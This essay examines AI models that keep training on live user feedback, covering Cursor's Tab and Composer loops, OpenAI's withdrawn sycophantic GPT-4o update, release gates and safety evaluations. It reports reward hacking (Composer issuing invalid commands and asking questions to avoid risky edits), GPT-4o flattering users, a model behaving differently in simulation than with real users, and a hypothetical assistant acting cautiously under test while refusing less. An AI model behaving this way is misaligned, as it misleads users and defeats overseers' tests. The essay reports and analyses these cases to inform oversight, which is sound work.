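Liu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, on whether users had approved or complained. Mistral improved on both a test of short questions and a test of longer, harder ones. Vicuna stayed at 6.09 or rose to 6.15 on the short questions, but fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3 on the harder ones. Using the content of complaints didn't reliably help either. Training on answers that a stronger model had rewritten with the complaint in view improved Vicuna on the short questions, but it did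 worse on the harder ones than when trained on answers written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

These studies used logs and a single round of training, but a few earlier projects ran repeated rounds with people. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports that a model improved over long deployments by learning from users' implicit reactions, in a task designed for the study. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), an agent went through 11 rounds of deployment and training on users' reactions to its individual actions. After each round, the researchers measured progress by checking by hand how often the agent had carried out its instructions correctly, rather than relying on those reactions.

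## Frequent updates in deployed products

Companies run much larger loops than these on real users, and the main evidence about them is the companies' own accounts. Cursor has described two such loops. The company became part of SpaceX in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and its code editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The public accounts of its training use the older product names.

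### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next code change and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), so evidence about which suggestions people want builds up quickly.

Some suggestions are better left unshown. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this in 2022 with a small separate model that scored each situation from 11 inputs and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

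0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a chance above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The calculation needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from making fewer unwanted ones.

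Users can't react to suggestions they never see, so over a long stream of feedback the model could become too cautious in a rarely used programming language and stay that way. The overall acceptance rate might even rise while this happens. Cursor's post gives no figures by language.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code, often over dozens of steps. Cursor first trains it on simulated coding tasks. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor does this because people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback.

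Cursor trains its model on live user interactions in a cycle that it described in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. A training run uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, rather than confining the change to a separate adapter. Cursor then runs its evaluation suites to check for significant drops in performance and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data almost entirely on-policy.

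Because each user sees only one attempt at a task, live feedback is noisier than simulation, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. The changes in edits and follow-ups are probably relative, like the change in speed. If so, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7%. Their post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the uncertainty in the results.

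### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Live training also rewarded behaviour that Cursor did not want. At first, the company discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

If a model fails a task 80% of the time and receives a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt averages −0.6, so training makes real attempts less likely. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken commands, so training did not directly make those commands more or less likely. But because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken commands became more likely as real attempts became less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

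The other case concerned edits. Part of the reward depended on the code the agent wrote, so asking the user a question carried no risk of a penalty. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

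Neither case looks like forgetting. The agent could presumably still write the code, but training had rewarded it more for avoiding the task. The second case affects how to read the A/B test. If the agent avoids risky edits, a larger share of its remaining edits will survive, so a higher survival rate shows improvement only if the agent still edits as often. The published results do not include the editing rate.

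### What the disclosures leave out

The largest gap is the lack of data on retention over a long run. One version every five hours would amount to about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor has not published how scores on a fixed set of old tasks change across successive live updates, or said how many versions failed the regression tests. Cassano also declined to describe the reward signal behind Composer 2's main training.

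Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench as a set of tasks from the company's engineers' own coding sessions. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality, interruptions, and questions that the agent should answer without editing anything. CursorBench would be a good retention test if it stayed the same, but Cursor regularly updates it with harder tasks. Cursor's Lee Robinson suggests replacing an evaluation once models cluster around 90%, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of his talk. This makes sense for measuring progress, but developers should keep running the tasks a model already solves, because those are the ones needed to measure forgetting.

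Cursor may not regard every loss of ability as a fault. Cassano compares a model to a storage drive with limited capacity and wants all of that capacity devoted to software engineering inside Cursor, with the weights freed from "distractions". Cursor could therefore accept Composer becoming worse at poetry or Portuguese, which would be a serious failure in a general chatbot.

The small size of each update is not much reassurance, because small changes can add up. In Composer 2's simulated training, the weight changes from one step compressed to a few gigabytes, although the model has about a trillion weights. Cursor does not report how far the weights moved in total during live training.

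Newer disclosures describe slower ways of using feedback. Robinson says Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find weaknesses, then builds evaluations and harder training tasks to address them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training with short written hints, much like the hint loss in OpenClaw-RL, but does not mention the five-hour cycle. Composer 2.5 starts from the same public model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Cursor restarted training from there, it discarded any damage from earlier live updates. Composer 2.5's successors also depend on large new training runs. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) credits a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

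### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's updates came months apart, but it still had to withdraw one within days. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

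OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published on 2 May, lists several changes combined in the update, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

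An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine like this. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.15. Either signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.05, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations and a small A/B test gave good results, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it. That test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that came partly from optimising ratings.

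### Forgetting or a changed objective

This update counts as forgetting under the usual formula because it made the model more sycophantic, and the earlier behaviour was still right by OpenAI's published principles. A retention test on flattery would have shown a drop in performance.

OpenAI, however, traces the problem to the reward, which covered the behaviour but, on balance, favoured the wrong version of it. Interference, by contrast, damages behaviour that the new training leaves out. Mixing old prompts with new ones would not have helped, because the same reward would have scored the answers to both.

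OpenAI also writes that each update involves new post-training, which starts from a pretrained base model. If the April version started from that base, it had never learned the previous version's restraint about flattery and couldn't have forgotten it. If it continued from the previous version, it could also have lost some of that restraint through interference. OpenAI does not specify which it was, so a changed objective is the better-supported explanation, though forgetting may have contributed. OpenAI could test for forgetting by training two copies with the new reward, one from the base and one from the previous version, and comparing how much each flatters users.

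A penalty on departures from the previous version would have slowed the shift toward flattery, but replaying old prompts under the new reward would have reinforced it. Restoring the weight of the primary reward signal would address the cause. OpenAI's remedies mostly concern how it approves releases. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add evaluations for sycophancy.

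### Gates, staged release and rollback

A regression gate blocks a new version of a model if the model's test score falls by more than a set margin. Staged release gives the new version to a few users first, so that any fault the gate missed harms fewer people. Rollback restores an earlier version, provided the developer kept it.

Rollback gets harder as updates become more frequent. OpenAI took about two days after full release to recognise the problem. In that time, a five-hour cycle could produce nine more versions, each trained partly on reactions to a faulty model. The developer would have to restore a version from before the fault and remove the feedback collected since. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which shortens the delay in recognising faults that users notice at once. Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen again as agents take on longer tasks.

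Gates that compare each version only with the previous one also miss losses that are small each time. Suppose a chatbot scores 80% on a set of old tasks, and each update improves it on users' recent complaints but lowers that score by 0.2 points. A gate that allows a drop of at most 1 point from the previous version would pass every update, while a gate that allows a drop of at most 3 points from the first version would block the sixteenth.

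| Update | Score on old tasks | Change from previous version | Gate against previous version | Change from first version | Gate against first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | −0.2 | Pass | −0.2 | Pass |
| 15 | 77.0 | −0.2 | Pass | −3.0 | Pass |
| 16 | 76.8 | −0.2 | Pass | −3.2 | Fail |
| 50 | 70.0 | −0.2 | Pass | −10.0 | Fail |

If the only release check compares each update with the previous version, the chatbot loses 10 points in 50 updates. That takes about a year with weekly updates, or ten and a half days with an update every five hours. Rolling back one version at the end would recover only 0.2 points.

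Making the gate strict enough to catch each loss requires a much larger test. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and exactly one of two successive versions is right on 5% of them. Chance then moves the measured difference by about 0.7 points, which hides a loss of 0.2 points. Reducing the noise to 0.1 points would take about 50,000 questions. The accumulated loss is much easier to detect because it is larger.

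Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that changes after approval. In their scheme, much like the chatbot's updates, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. Simple policies regularly let accuracy decline, including one that compared each candidate only with the version currently in use.

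Comparing only with the first version is also risky, because a model that had improved from 80% to 86% could fall back to 77% and still pass. The better policies compared each candidate with all earlier approved versions and limited the expected number of bad approvals over the whole series. They controlled the decline and still approved most useful updates.

Feng, Emerson and Simon assume a constant population of patients and representative data on how the software performs, which a chatbot's developer rarely has. Testing more abilities also produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 40 separate abilities and each test wrongly fails 5% of harmless updates, 87% of harmless updates will fail at least one test. The developer must then accept many blocked releases or widen the margins, which lets more small losses through.

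### Do safety evaluations expire?

Safety evaluations face the same problem with higher stakes. Outside experts usually test one version of a model, and their results are supposed to describe the model people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this works only while the weights stay frozen. Once a model learns from its users, the report describes an earlier version.

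The essay imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning for six months. Conversations with security researchers teach it more about exploiting software flaws, so the assessment of its dangerous abilities goes out of date. Users who object to refusals often have legitimate reasons, so learning from user satisfaction gradually makes it refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the style of an official test and behave more cautiously during one than with ordinary users.

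The essay contains no experiments, but there is some evidence for each step. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that refusals can weaken after ordinary fine-tuning, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Cassano says that during reinforcement learning, Cursor's model could sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaved differently in the two.

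The most direct reply is to test every version. Cursor already runs its own tests on each version, and the weights are fixed by the time a version reaches users, so those results are current. But a careful outside evaluation takes much longer than five hours. If experts needed two weeks to probe a model for help with biological weapons, up to 67 newer versions could appear before they finished. The argument is therefore strongest for slow, expensive evaluations. The Oxford essay adds that if conversations from constant testing enter the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The developer could avoid this by keeping those conversations out of the feedback stream, provided it can identify them.

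Another reply is to limit the total change. The essay proposes keeping a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again whenever it moves too far. This matches the gate against the first version, and it would let evaluators concentrate on the few versions that cross the limit. Choosing the measure of distance is difficult. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous, and the probability of refusing those prompts falls from 0.99 to 0.01 while all other answers stay the same. The average KL divergence across all prompts is about 0.0045, a fiftieth of the divergence when the probability of a single yes-or-no answer moves from 0.8 to 0.5. A limit on average change would allow this, so dangerous prompts need a separate limit.

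American regulators have adopted a related approach for medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) explains how manufacturers can get planned changes to AI software approved in advance. They can then make those changes without a new application for each, though some other modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. This approach suits software with a narrow purpose and a clear measure of accuracy, but a chatbot's developer would struggle to list in advance what the model will learn from millions of users.

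The Oxford essay also suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and logging what the model learns from each update. As with other forms of parameter isolation, this separation works only if the parts that learn are switched off for dangerous requests. A log would help explain a fault after someone had found it.

Freezing the weights would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode, because OpenAI evaluated the version it released but had no release test for sycophancy. Testing every version and limiting total change both depend on measuring the behaviour that goes wrong.
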